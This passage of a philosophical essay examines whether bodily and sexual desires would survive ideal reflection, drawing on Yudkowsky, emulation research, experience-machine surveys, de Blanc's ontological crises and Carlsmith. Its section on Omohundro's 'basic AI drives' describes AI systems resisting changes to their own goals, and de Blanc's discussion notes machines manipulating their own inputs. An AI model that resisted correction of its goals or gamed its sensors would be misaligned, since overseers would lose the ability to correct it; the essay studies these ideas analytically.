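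If two women have equally little sexual desire, and one grieves over it while the other is content, only the first can have a disorder. They differ in how they feel about their lack of desire, which is close to a difference in second-order desires.

But the diagnostic rule only approximates Railton's test. The first woman may be distressed because her husband is threatening to leave, in which case she might prefer a kinder husband to a stronger libido. Another woman might wish she wanted sex more without being distressed about it. Distress also reflects what people know now, while Railton's test depends on what they would want with full information. Still, the diagnostic rule does suggest that people need not all reach the same answer on reflection. Gordon could want his desire back and the contented woman could want to stay as she is, without either being mistaken.

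### Why altering desire alters other things

Gordon described losing one desire as a change in who he was. *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on the dangers of redesigning human feelings, argues more generally that people's desires are connected to who they are. His main example is a man who wants to become female but "otherwise identical".

A man given a female body first needs a new map of his body in his brain and new physical skills. If he is a master of martial arts, he will have to practise for another year. He will still be attracted to women, and Yudkowsky describes him at this stage as a man wearing a female body like clothing. Giving him a woman's psychology would mean rearranging much of his brain, and Yudkowsky thinks doing that all at once would replace him with somebody else.

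Memory is a further difficulty, because the new woman would remember being attracted to someone but would no longer have the brain circuits that she had felt the attraction with. To understand her own past, she would need to keep the male circuits alongside the female ones. Yudkowsky concludes that the only way to turn the man into a woman and keep him the same person is to build a kind of mind that has never existed.

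Several readers objected. A transgender woman said Yudkowsky was assuming that gendered behaviour is wired into the brain from birth. In her experience, gender identity works like other social identities, such as religion. Another reader thought there was no objective fact about whether the woman would be the same person as the man, so he could decide that she was. A third suggested that most people who are curious about being the other sex would be satisfied with a different body and whatever adjustments their brains made on their own.

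These objections weaken the claim that changing sex requires a new kind of mind, but not the more modest claim that sexual desire is connected to memories, skills and relationships, so that a change to one will affect the others. The cancer patients support this modest claim, since losing desire changed some of their marriages and Gordon's sense of who he was. But their cases also show that suppressing a desire is much easier than Yudkowsky's example might suggest. A daily pill can do it, and sexual function generally returns if testosterone does.

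The essay doesn't show that sexual desire would survive ideal reflection. The difficulty of changing a desire is a reason to be careful, but a person can reflect on a change without making it, and might decide they would welcome it if it were safe. Yudkowsky says we can't keep exactly these emotions forever, and doubts that anyone will still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun goes cold. He also opposes replacing emotions at random. He ends by asking what distinguishes good emotional changes from bad ones, but doesn't answer.

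His warning that someone who makes the wrong change won't want to change back bears on fixed points. Suppose a man with values *V₀* alters himself and ends up with values *V₁*. If *E(V₁) = V₁*, further reflection will never make him regret the change, even if it would have horrified him beforehand. Stability after the change is therefore no evidence that the change was good.

### Made-to-order partners

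Two weeks later Yudkowsky published *Interpersonal Entanglement*, which deals with a different way of changing sexual life. A friend had told him that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with "catgirls", by which Yudkowsky means made-to-order partners with no consciousness. When Yudkowsky said the friend would get bored, the friend replied that he would modify his brain to prevent it. Within a couple of years the friend had changed his mind, without any experience of such partners.

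Yudkowsky objects that love may be the most complicated thing people do. It combines elements of befriending people, negotiating with allies and outwitting enemies. Lovers also share each other's feelings through sympathy, so that one winces when the other does. If people got the same pleasure from a partner without a mind, they would lose all this, and their most complex remaining enjoyment would be simpler than love.

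Yudkowsky accepts that the existing arrangement between men and women works badly. The sexes evolved under conflicting reproductive interests, and neither evolved to make the other happy. For example, they want sex at different frequencies on average. He imagines men and women retreating to separate halves of the galaxy with their ideal artificial partners, which he finds rather sad. He would prefer to adjust both sexes slightly, and bets that a few small changes to behaviour or desire could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population.

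Suppose one partner wants sex four times a week and the other wants it once. A made-to-order partner could have sex with the first the other three times, or both people could change until they wanted it twice a week. Either solution would leave no desire unsatisfied, so we can't tell which is better by counting satisfied desires. Yudkowsky prefers the second because the couple would still have to deal with each other. His proposal preserves the relationship by changing the couple's desires, so it gives little support to the view that present desires should stay as they are.

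One reader challenged the claim that an artificial partner must make life simpler. A chess computer has no mind, but a world champion might find it a more interesting opponent than any human, and a well-designed artificial partner might likewise be more demanding than a human one. This is a good reply if complexity matters most, but it is less convincing if people want to be loved, because an unconscious partner can behave in complicated ways without loving anyone.

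In that case, the desire is partly about another person's feelings. An artificial partner might make a man feel wanted, but if he wants a real woman to want him, he would be wrong to think he had got this, just as Parfit's scientist would be wrong to think she had solved her problem. His desire can only be satisfied by another conscious being, though Yudkowsky's argument does not require that being to have a biological body.

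The argument also doesn't show that the sexual part of love would survive reflection. Some asexual people have romantic partners, and some of the cancer patients felt closer to their partners after treatment had damaged their sex lives. If complexity and mutual sympathy are what people value, they might keep those and give up sexual desire. Yudkowsky admits that he can't show why his wish for men and women to stay together should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

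Mutual desire also makes extrapolation harder because one person's answer may depend on someone else's. Suppose that Ann and Ben would each, on reflection, keep their sexual desire if the other did, and give it up if the other did. Two outcomes are then stable, one in which both keep it and one in which both give it up, so extrapolating Ann alone gives no answer. Yudkowsky's clause about people who "had grown up farther together" requires the machine to consider them jointly, but it doesn't determine which outcome results. If reflection starts from what they want now, Ann and Ben will keep the desire because they already have it, while an equally reflective couple who started without it would have no reason to acquire it.

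## Emulated people with simulated bodies

An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human, but the idea offers a clear way to test whether bodily desires require a biological body. An emulated woman would remember her favourite meals and presumably still want them, although she would have no physical stomach. Whether she could satisfy that desire depends on the body her programmers simulate for her and on what she wants from a meal.

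### What a simulated body has to supply

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, describes a system with three main parts. One program emulates the brain. Another simulates a body, turning the brain's motor signals into movement and sending sensations back. The third simulates the body's surroundings. The body could instead be a robot, or even a living body that the emulated brain controls through connections to its nerves.

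An emulated brain could run briefly without a body. Over longer periods it would probably deteriorate, because people who can't sense or move normally appear to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days.

The simulated body also has to supply the chemicals that blood carries to the brain, such as nutrients, hormones, salt and dissolved gases. Most of these go unnoticed until they act on a region such as the hypothalamus and make someone hungry or thirsty. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of compounds in the body's chemistry at about 2,000 to 2,500. They expect this part of the model to be fairly simple because most of the compounds change slowly compared with the firing of neurons.

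How realistic a simulated body must be depends on its purpose. An "adequate" body gives the brain enough of the right information to function, while a "convincing" one feels almost or exactly like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom say that simple nutrient and hormone models would be enough if someone wanted a realistic response to hunger and eating. Whether to include that response is a design decision, but the designers can't ignore hunger altogether, because the emulated brain would still have circuits that respond to glucose. A constant signal of plenty would presumably mean the emulated person was never hungry, and a constant signal of shortage would mean that no meal ever relieved the hunger.

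Flavour may be harder to simulate than hunger. The tongue has only a few types of receptor, but flavour also depends on texture and on smell, for which humans have about 350 working receptor genes. Simulating flavour plausibly might therefore require an unusually detailed physical model of whatever is in the mouth.

### Eating and sex in Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the Oxford workshop, forecasts a society of emulations in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects most of them to live and work in virtual reality, where they never have to go hungry. They can choose to eat and have sex, but they do not need to, because they run on electricity and reproduce by copying.

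Hanson still expects emulated people to have recognisably human desires. He assumes that engineers will copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them, so the appetites will be copied too. This is an extreme case of Phil Goetz's contraception example, because the appetites remain when their evolutionary purpose is entirely gone.

Indulging these appetites should also take little computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that surroundings convincing to all the senses would need several hundred trillion calculations a second, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain itself would need. Time may be the greater constraint. Hanson expects competition between copies to push wages down towards the cost of running them, and this could favour workers who spend less time on pleasures such as long dinners. But even if those workers prospered, that would not show what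 emulations would want on reflection.

### How far the research has got

Researchers are still a long way from emulating a person. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes the field, says a group is preparing a heavily revised roadmap because so much has changed since 2008. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, a collaboration of American laboratories, published a wiring map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has over a million times that volume.

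Researchers have got further with flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a map of an adult fruit fly's brain wiring to simulate the brain, which has more than 125,000 neurons. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that real flies need to start feeding. The simulation had no body, sugar or hunger. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a fly brain model controlling a simulated fly body, but a video is weak evidence of how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

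### One simulated meal

Suppose an emulated woman, Nadia, sits down to a simulated bowl of soup. If she wants the experience of eating it, a good enough simulation gives her that. (This assumes that emulations have experiences at all, which some philosophers deny.)

If Nadia wants soup to restore a depleted body, whether it can depends on how her virtual body is programmed. A bare virtual body has nothing to deplete. If the programmers include a glucose level that falls between meals, as in the set-point model of hunger, the soup can raise it again. But Nadia might care about nourishment because it keeps her alive, and the soup would not do that, since she runs on electricity. The programmers could fix this by linking her simulated glucose to the computer's battery, so that eating soup started the charger. Eating would then restore something that had really run down, even though she would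 still have no flesh.

If an emulated person wants the biological act of eating, virtual soup won't satisfy her. The living body that Sandberg and Bostrom mention would, even if her brain ran on a computer somewhere else.

| What Nadia wants | Virtual body that only tastes | Virtual body with a falling glucose level | Living body controlled by her emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
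| Restoring a depleted state | No | Yes, if a simulated shortage counts | Yes |
| The biological act | No | No | Yes |

Only the last desire needs flesh. Sexual desire divides in a similar way, and two emulated lovers could also want each other.

### The experience machine

The table doesn't cover which of these things people want. The closest evidence comes from Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick presumed that nearly everyone would refuse to plug in for life. Philosophers took this as a strong reason to reject hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good for us in itself.

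For decades, philosophers mostly relied on their own reactions to Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked first-year philosophy and marketing students whether they would accept Nozick's offer, and most refused. But many may have had reasons other than the unreality of life in the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as fear that the machine would break down.

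They may also have had status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the offer. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, he asked students to imagine that a man comes to their door, explains that their whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether they want to unplug. He told some students that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

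Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He asked his students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed his time in the machine far more. Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that such a large difference in pleasure could outweigh reality even for people who value reality a great deal. He gave online participants a version of the case in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

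In later surveys, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), one group of American adults considered a one-person machine containing enhanced copies of everyone they liked. Another group considered the same machine after hearing that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
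| Stay in the machine or go to prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or go to Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% |
| Machine for one | 140 | 42% |
| Machine for one, family and friends already in others | 101 | 68% |

(Rowland gives 82 people for the original Boris survey. Weijers's own notes give 77, which fits the reported 54.5% exactly, as 42 out of 77.)

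### How much of the refusal is status quo bias?

The Monaco result is better evidence of status quo bias than the prison result, which gets quoted as dramatic evidence because the share choosing reality falls from 84% to about 13%. Hardly anyone wants to go to prison, so much of that fall may have nothing to do with the status quo. In the Monaco version, reality meant a millionaire's life. If people cared only about pleasure and reality, a large majority of the students should have chosen it, but only half did. Each group had only 24 people, though, so the percentages are rough.

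Weijers's surveys allow a better estimate of how much the bias matters. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the Boris case than for Nozick's offer. He attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly between the two lives. An earlier pair of surveys, with 93 and 124 students, also found a difference of about 12 points from the even split. So the bias explains at least 12 points of the original 84% refusal, and perhaps 24 if choosing for a stranger also raises support by weakening the bias. Weijers's own slide gives the figure as 25%, between question marks. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as another possible cause of refusal.

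Some of what looks like bias may also be good sense. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who stay where they are keep the people and places they love, and that wanting to keep them is rational. The last two rows of the table support him. The share of participants accepting the machine rose from 42% to 68% once they could no longer be with their families in reality. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) concludes that continuing our relationships, even with digital copies, matters more to us than reality does. That seems too strong, because 58% turned down the machine in the first of those surveys, even though it also offered copies that were better than the originals. A natural reading is that many people want their actual loved ones while they can have them and would settle for copies when they can't.

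Rowland's result is the clearest evidence that people care about reality for its own sake, since 73 of his 81 participants chose it even though it offered no extra happiness. His survey didn't include "equally good" as an answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. Rowland replies that he also asked for reasons, and that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. I don't expect a third option would reverse such a large majority. But even someone who cared only slightly about reality would choose it when nothing else was at stake, so the survey doesn't measure how much pleasure people would give up for it.

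None of these studies concerned a meal. The closest may be *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), which offered people either the machine or a pill that provided pleasant experiences; 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The pill changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact, so perhaps many people would accept a drug that made real soup delicious but refuse to hallucinate the soup.

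Someone could also refuse Nozick's machine but agree to emulation. His machine deceives people and isolates them. Nadia knows that her soup is simulated, and if she shares it with an emulated friend, she has real company. She still lacks real soup, and the surveys don't show how many people would mind that.

### What "eating" means in a new model of the world

A machine with the goal of keeping people fed would face the same uncertainty when it first encountered Nadia. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the general problem. Programmers may state a machine's goal in terms of one model of the world, or ontology, and the machine may later replace that model with a better one in which the old terms have no clear meaning. For example, a machine with the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature may define temperature by the motion of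 atoms. It will have trouble applying that definition when it adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms.

Defining the goal entirely by the machine's own sensations would avoid this problem, because they don't depend on the model. De Blanc rejects this approach because we want machines to change the world, and a machine whose goal concerns only its inputs may manipulate those inputs instead, like a person who plugs into Nozick's experience machine.

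His alternative is to translate. Let *O₀* be the old model, *O₁* the new one, and *U* the function that gives each state in *O₀* a value. He looks for a map *φ* from the states of *O₁* to those of *O₀*, so that the value of a new state *x* is

*U(φ(x))*

The map may also divide a new state among several old ones, with a probability for each. De Blanc chooses *φ* and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model reproduces, as closely as possible, the other's predictions of what the machine will sense and what its actions will do.

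De Blanc tries this on a machine whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its model of the corridor has four squares at first and is then corrected to five. The best mapping his program found in ten runs matches the new right-hand end to the old one, so the machine still goes to the end. De Blanc admits that, at a stretch, one might think it should stop a square short, since the corridor is longer than in the original model.

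Suppose a machine's goal is for Nadia to be eating. At first, its model has two states, eating (worth 1) and not eating (worth 0). It has two actions, serving food and clearing it away, and one sensor that detects whether she is tasting anything. The machine then learns that a person can be living or emulated, which gives its model four states.

| State in the new model | Sensor reading | Matching old state | Value |
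|---|---|---|---|
| Living and eating | Taste | Eating | 1 |
| Living and not eating | No taste | Not eating | 0 |
| Emulated and eating | Taste | Eating | 1 |
| Emulated and not eating | No taste | Not eating | 0 |

Simulated eating gets the full value because matching it entirely to the old "eating" state gives the smallest mismatch. Suppose the map matches it to "eating" with probability *p* and to "not eating" otherwise. The old model then predicts a taste with probability *p*, while the sensor always detects one. De Blanc's measure of mismatch for this reading is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is one half and falls to zero only when *p* = 1. Serving and clearing work the same way for living and emulated people, so they give no reason to choose a different *p*. Nothing in the machine's goal would therefore count against replacing Nadia's body with a simulation if that made her easier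 to feed.

This result depends on the sensor. Suppose the machine had used a scanner that detected food in her stomach. An emulation has no stomach to scan, but her program could report what was in the simulated one. De Blanc assumes that the sensors stay the same and leaves open what to do when they change. Somebody therefore has to decide, before the method can begin, whether the program's report counts as the same reading as the scan. If it does, simulated eating is again worth 1; otherwise, the method assigns it no value. The old model doesn't settle this, because everyone who ate had a living stomach when the programmers wrote it, so they had no reason to record whether a living stomach was part of the goal.

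## People who can edit their own desires

Nadia, the emulated woman, could turn her hunger down, sharpen it or delete it, because it would be part of a program. People with living brains mostly can't do this, although some already do something cruder when they take a drug that weakens their appetite. If someone can edit her desires, even a desire that she would keep whatever facts she learned may disappear, because she can decide to remove it.

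A well-known argument from AI theory suggests that someone who could edit her own desires would leave her values alone. Anyone with a goal has a reason to protect it, because changing a goal is usually a poor way to achieve it. If the argument worked for humans, a whole set of human values could stay fixed even when people were free to change them.

### The pill that Gandhi refuses

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including one to protect their own goals, unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a system that loves books and an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning them. Suppose the system expects to save 100 books if it keeps its goal and to burn 100 if it accepts the new one. It has to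 decide using its current goal, by which the change is a disaster, even though it would count the burning as a success afterwards.

In the human version, as told by LessWrong contributor erratio, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing any of his other values. He refuses because he does not want his future self to do things that his present self is not comfortable with, even though his future self would not regret them.

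Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes learning more about what is right, which can correct a person's views, from taking such a pill, which changes those views without changing what is right. The distinction is clear enough in Gandhi's case, but less clear for a woman who takes an appetite suppressant, stops caring about food and believes she has learned that eating is pointless.

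Omohundro gives three exceptions to the argument. In one, an agent adopts a taste for costly revenge and lets its enemies know, in order to deter them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. He also points out that the argument covers terminal values but not instrumental ones.

Even Gandhi might take the pill in some circumstances. erratio asks what Gandhi should do if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI. If his goal is for as few people as possible to die, and the pill would lead him to kill one person and save a thousand, he should take it, because achieving the goal matters more than protecting it. If his goal is never to become a killer, he should refuse the pill even if the thousand die.

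The blogger Scott Alexander published a version in 2012 in which the change comes in small steps. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that weakens his aversion to murder by 1%. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, so he accepts. He now minds murder slightly less, which makes the next offer slightly easier to accept. Unless he commits in advance to a stopping point, he may end up with values he would have refused to adopt in one step.

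### Why the argument fits people badly

People often let their terminal values change, and sometimes they deliberately change them. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, predicting that she will come to love it for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to be the kind of person who loves someone in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes coming to love the child.

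An appetite also gives a person little reason to keep it. Gandhi wants people to stay alive whether or not he goes on wanting it, so the pill threatens something he cares about. Hunger is a conditional desire, since Nadia wants to eat only while she is hungry, so she could delete it without leaving it unsatisfied. The goal-preservation argument therefore applies to an appetite only if the person has some other desire that favors keeping it, such as a wish to remain someone who enjoys food.

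Another difficulty is that the argument assumes an agent has one consistent set of goals. Clara, for example, craves sweets and wishes she didn't, and a pill would end the craving. Telling her to protect her goals doesn't help her decide whether to take it, because protecting the craving means refusing the pill, while protecting her wish to be rid of the craving means taking it.

On Railton's account, the second-order desire takes priority. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why a desire should have more authority simply because it is about another desire. Second-order desires can also be the worse ones. A young man whose parents taught him that sex is shameful may wish he felt no attraction to anybody, and a sympathetic friend might tell him to get rid of the shame instead.

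Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such conflicts, because inconsistent preferences are costly. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive round in circles forever, using up petrol and never getting anywhere better by her own standards. She can cure this by dropping any one of the three preferences:

| Preference she drops | Her ranking afterwards |
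|---|---|
| Chicago over Memphis | Memphis, New York, Chicago |
| Memphis over New York | New York, Chicago, Memphis |
| New York over Chicago | Chicago, Memphis, New York |

The cures all stop the waste equally well, but each leaves her with a different favourite city. Her wish to be consistent gives her a reason to change her preferences, but no reason to choose one cure over another. She may well defend a ranking once she has settled on it, but the goal-preservation argument doesn't explain how she got there.

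### How an early argument can decide the outcome

People who reflect on a conflict tend to build on what they have already concluded. A man who leans towards keeping his appetite might take up cooking, make friends who love food and notice new reasons to care about meals. A man who leans towards giving it up might eat alone and quickly, and find fewer things about eating that he would miss.

A made-up rule shows what can happen if reflection works like this. Let *a* be the strength of someone's attachment to an appetite, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). After each round of reflection, the new strength is

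*a + 2a(1 − a)(a − 0.5)*

Reflection strengthens an attachment when *a* is above 0.5 and weakens it when *a* is below 0.5, because the last factor changes sign there. If *a* starts at 0.6, it rises by 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.048 in the first round.

| Round | Starting from 0.6 | Starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
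| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

One person ends up almost completely attached to the appetite and the other almost indifferent to it. The values 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points, which the rule leaves unchanged, but 0.5 is unstable because any small departure from it grows by about half in each round.

Suppose that a woman starts at 0.5 and will hear two arguments, one that raises her attachment by 0.1 and one that lowers it by 0.1. If she hears both at once, they cancel. If she hears the favourable one first and reflects for three rounds, she reaches 0.803. The unfavourable one then takes her down to 0.703, still well above 0.5, and she goes on towards 1. If she hears them in the opposite order, she falls to 0.197, recovers to 0.297 and goes on towards 0. She has the same information in both cases, but her final values depend on which argument came first.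 Railton's step-by-step method has to assume that the order doesn't affect the result.

Both endings satisfy *E(V) = V*, so their stability doesn't show which is right. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* lists reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments all fit together, among the processes whose test for convergence is self-referential. In these processes, the resulting values are used to judge whether the process has finished.

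The result depends on the rule. If each round instead moved people halfway towards 0.7, someone starting at 0.6 would move to 0.65 and then 0.675, someone starting at 0.4 would move to 0.55 and then 0.625, and both would approach 0.7. An early argument would then delay the outcome without changing it. Which sort of rule describes real reflection about food or sex is a psychological question, and nobody has watched people reflect for long enough to answer it.

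### Advisers who have lived every life

An ideal adviser was supposed to avoid such accidents by knowing everything. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could know everything in the way the theory requires. The adviser has to compare the lives someone might lead, and she would need to experience some of them herself because a written description would not convey what they are like.

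Suppose the adviser has to compare a life of hearty appetite with a life without hunger. If she lives the second after forty years of wonderful dinners that she still remembers, it will seem empty in a way that it wouldn't to someone who had never known anything else. Sobel's own example is an Amish life, which is partly shaped by not knowing the alternatives. Someone who has already lived several of those alternatives can't find out what that life is like.

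The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that she would then have many vivid memories, each formed by someone with different standards for judging a life, and it's unclear which standards she should use to weigh them against one another. He also worries that an adviser with such powers might see ordinary human life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and think her ordinary self better off dead.

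Connie Rosati's objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) starts from the idea that what people can appreciate depends on their temperament. A gregarious woman who loves long, noisy dinners may be unable to feel what a hermit enjoys about fasting, however much she learns about it. An adviser who could appreciate every life would need temperaments that no single person can combine. If she had them anyway, she would be so unlike the original woman that it is hard to see why her opinion should carry any weight.

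Several replies are available:

- The worry that the adviser would find ordinary life worthless seems to overlook Railton's distinction between what an adviser wants for herself and what she would want in the other person's position.
- Most decisions don't require a ranking of every possible life. To decide whether to keep her hunger, Nadia needs to know about life with it and life without it. She could run copies of herself that tried the two in different orders and see whether the order mattered.
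- Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, discussing extrapolated volition in 2013, suggested using many partly informed advisers. Versions of a person who had developed along different paths would form a kind of parliament, and would vote and bargain.

These replies answer much of Sobel's objection, at least for a limited question like Nadia's, but less of Rosati's. People take advice from doctors who are nothing like them, but a patient and her doctor usually agree that she should get well. Nadia can't assume that she and her adviser share an aim when the question is what to value in the first place, and a parliament of strangers has the same problem as a single stranger. Somebody must also choose the parliament's members and voting rules.

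### Choices that no fact settles

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith develops this last problem into a general argument against treating idealised values as an authority. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a particular place in its code. Anyone could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check that place to confirm that its values hadn't changed. People have no such place, because their beliefs, habits and wants form a tangle. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into a clear set of values, but there are no prior values to check the result against.

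Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and he can't explain their appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. The actual Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies. He knows he would choose the machines if he became galaxy Joe. But he also knows that rewiring his brain could make him want to eat bricks, so the fact that some process would make him want something is not enough reason to choose it.

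More facts don't always help to distinguish insight from tampering. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to him. He now considers that brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say it had opened his eyes. What he ends up valuing depends partly on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and he can't settle that by learning more about the book.

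A person's own attitudes may not select the right procedure, though Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" relies on them. People are often as divided about how to reflect as about everything else, and Carlsmith thinks their present preferences about reflection can be mistaken too. Some people would happily choose a procedure that immediately locked in their current opinions. Appealing instead to the procedure they would choose if idealised is circular, and a bad procedure can easily pass that test, since someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

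There is also no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought about a question for a thousand years, he could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or whether another group should have checked each step.

For appetites, choosing a procedure includes settling some very basic matters. Someone has to decide whether the idealised Nadia is hungry while she deliberates and whether she has ever been in love, just as someone has to decide an idealised man's hormone levels.

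Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. Many procedures may lead to similar conclusions on a good deal, and hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that this would be a mistake. Where the procedures lead to different conclusions, he thinks he has to choose which to follow, and that this choice partly creates his values. One reader added that this makes deference risky for people with firm convictions, who may give up something they think worth fighting for in exchange for the outcome of a somewhat arbitrary process.

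This modest view seems right, and it gives limited support to keeping some bodily desires. If nearly every reasonable procedure favoured keeping the pleasure of eating, we wouldn't need to know which procedure was best. Evidence from people whose appetites have changed makes such agreement fairly plausible for the pleasure of eating, but much less plausible for sexual desire.

### Whether different people would agree

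If one person's reflection can lead to several different outcomes, agreement among billions of people looks harder to reach. Coherent extrapolated volition requires some such agreement before a machine steers the future.

There is a reasonable case for expecting people's moral views to converge. Human beings have similar bodies, genes and brains, and grow up in broadly similar ways. Many of their moral disputes are about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and better information should settle a lot of these. Future AI systems could also point out errors of reasoning that have divided people for centuries. Over the last few hundred years, moral views in many countries have moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the position of women. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers can discover, people might keep getting closer to them.

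In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls strong convergence a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Some of his friends would be content with a future of one perfect experience repeated forever, or of life in experience machines. Yudkowsky had used both examples to illustrate how fragile value is. If these friends kept their views on reflection, Yudkowsky would apparently find their ideal future almost worthless, even though they are as human as he is.

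People who agree about familiar cases can disagree completely about extreme ones. Carlsmith mentions utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible and others who want only to minimise suffering. They would support many of the same charities, but given total control of the universe, the first group would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Similarly, two people who give to famine relief might find that one wants everybody to eat splendid meals for ever while the other wants nobody to have to eat again.

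In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are similarly pessimistic about full agreement. They think present agreement is misleading because it mostly concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once people have plenty of these, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, where they differ more. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could move their views much further apart, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are at most 20 metres apart after walking 10 metres each but could be 200 miles apart after walking 100 miles each.

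The ability to edit themselves lets people's values change further. Forethought expects that some people would stay basically human, others would enhance their biological bodies, and others would upload themselves and then take on many different forms. People might also consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. Each change would affect how a person judged the next one, so people who began with very similar values could steadily diverge.

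Two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on exactly what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people reflecting in their own ways would answer all such questions identically, unless there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may find them so alien that they don't care to act on them. Many people wouldn't follow their idealised selves anyway. A man might still buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would spend the money on strangers.

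These arguments succeed against the hope that everyone would agree on a single best future, but they matter less to whether people may go on eating. Carlsmith thinks that many humans would make the future far better than a paperclip-maximiser would. Forethought puts more hope in trade than in agreement. In its example, people with conventional tastes take the Milky Way and a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies they can reach between them, so both groups get nearly everything they want. People who want to keep their appetites would need far less than a galaxy. The bargain could fail if one side cared about how the other lived, for example if some people thought hunger an evil that nobody should suffer.

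### What people say they would change

Psychologists have asked what people would be willing to change about themselves now, though no study can show what they would edit after ideal reflection. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin published four studies of attitudes to drugs that would enhance healthy young people. In the first, they asked about 19 traits, including reflexes, memory, self-confidence, empathy and kindness. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who someone is, and only about one in ten said they would take a drug to become kinder.

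Goal preservation doesn't explain this well. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him crueller, but if he values kindness, he has no obvious reason to refuse one that made him kinder. Some participants may have thought they were already kind enough. But the pattern suggests that people also want to protect who they are, even when changing might serve their goals better.

In the last study, the researchers reduced this reluctance just by changing the slogan in an advertisement for an imaginary drug. When the slogan presented the drug as helping people to become who they are, instead of more than who they are, interest in enhancing a fundamental trait rose and the usual preference for less fundamental enhancements disappeared. Because a slogan could remove this preference, it is poor evidence of what anyone would want on reflection.

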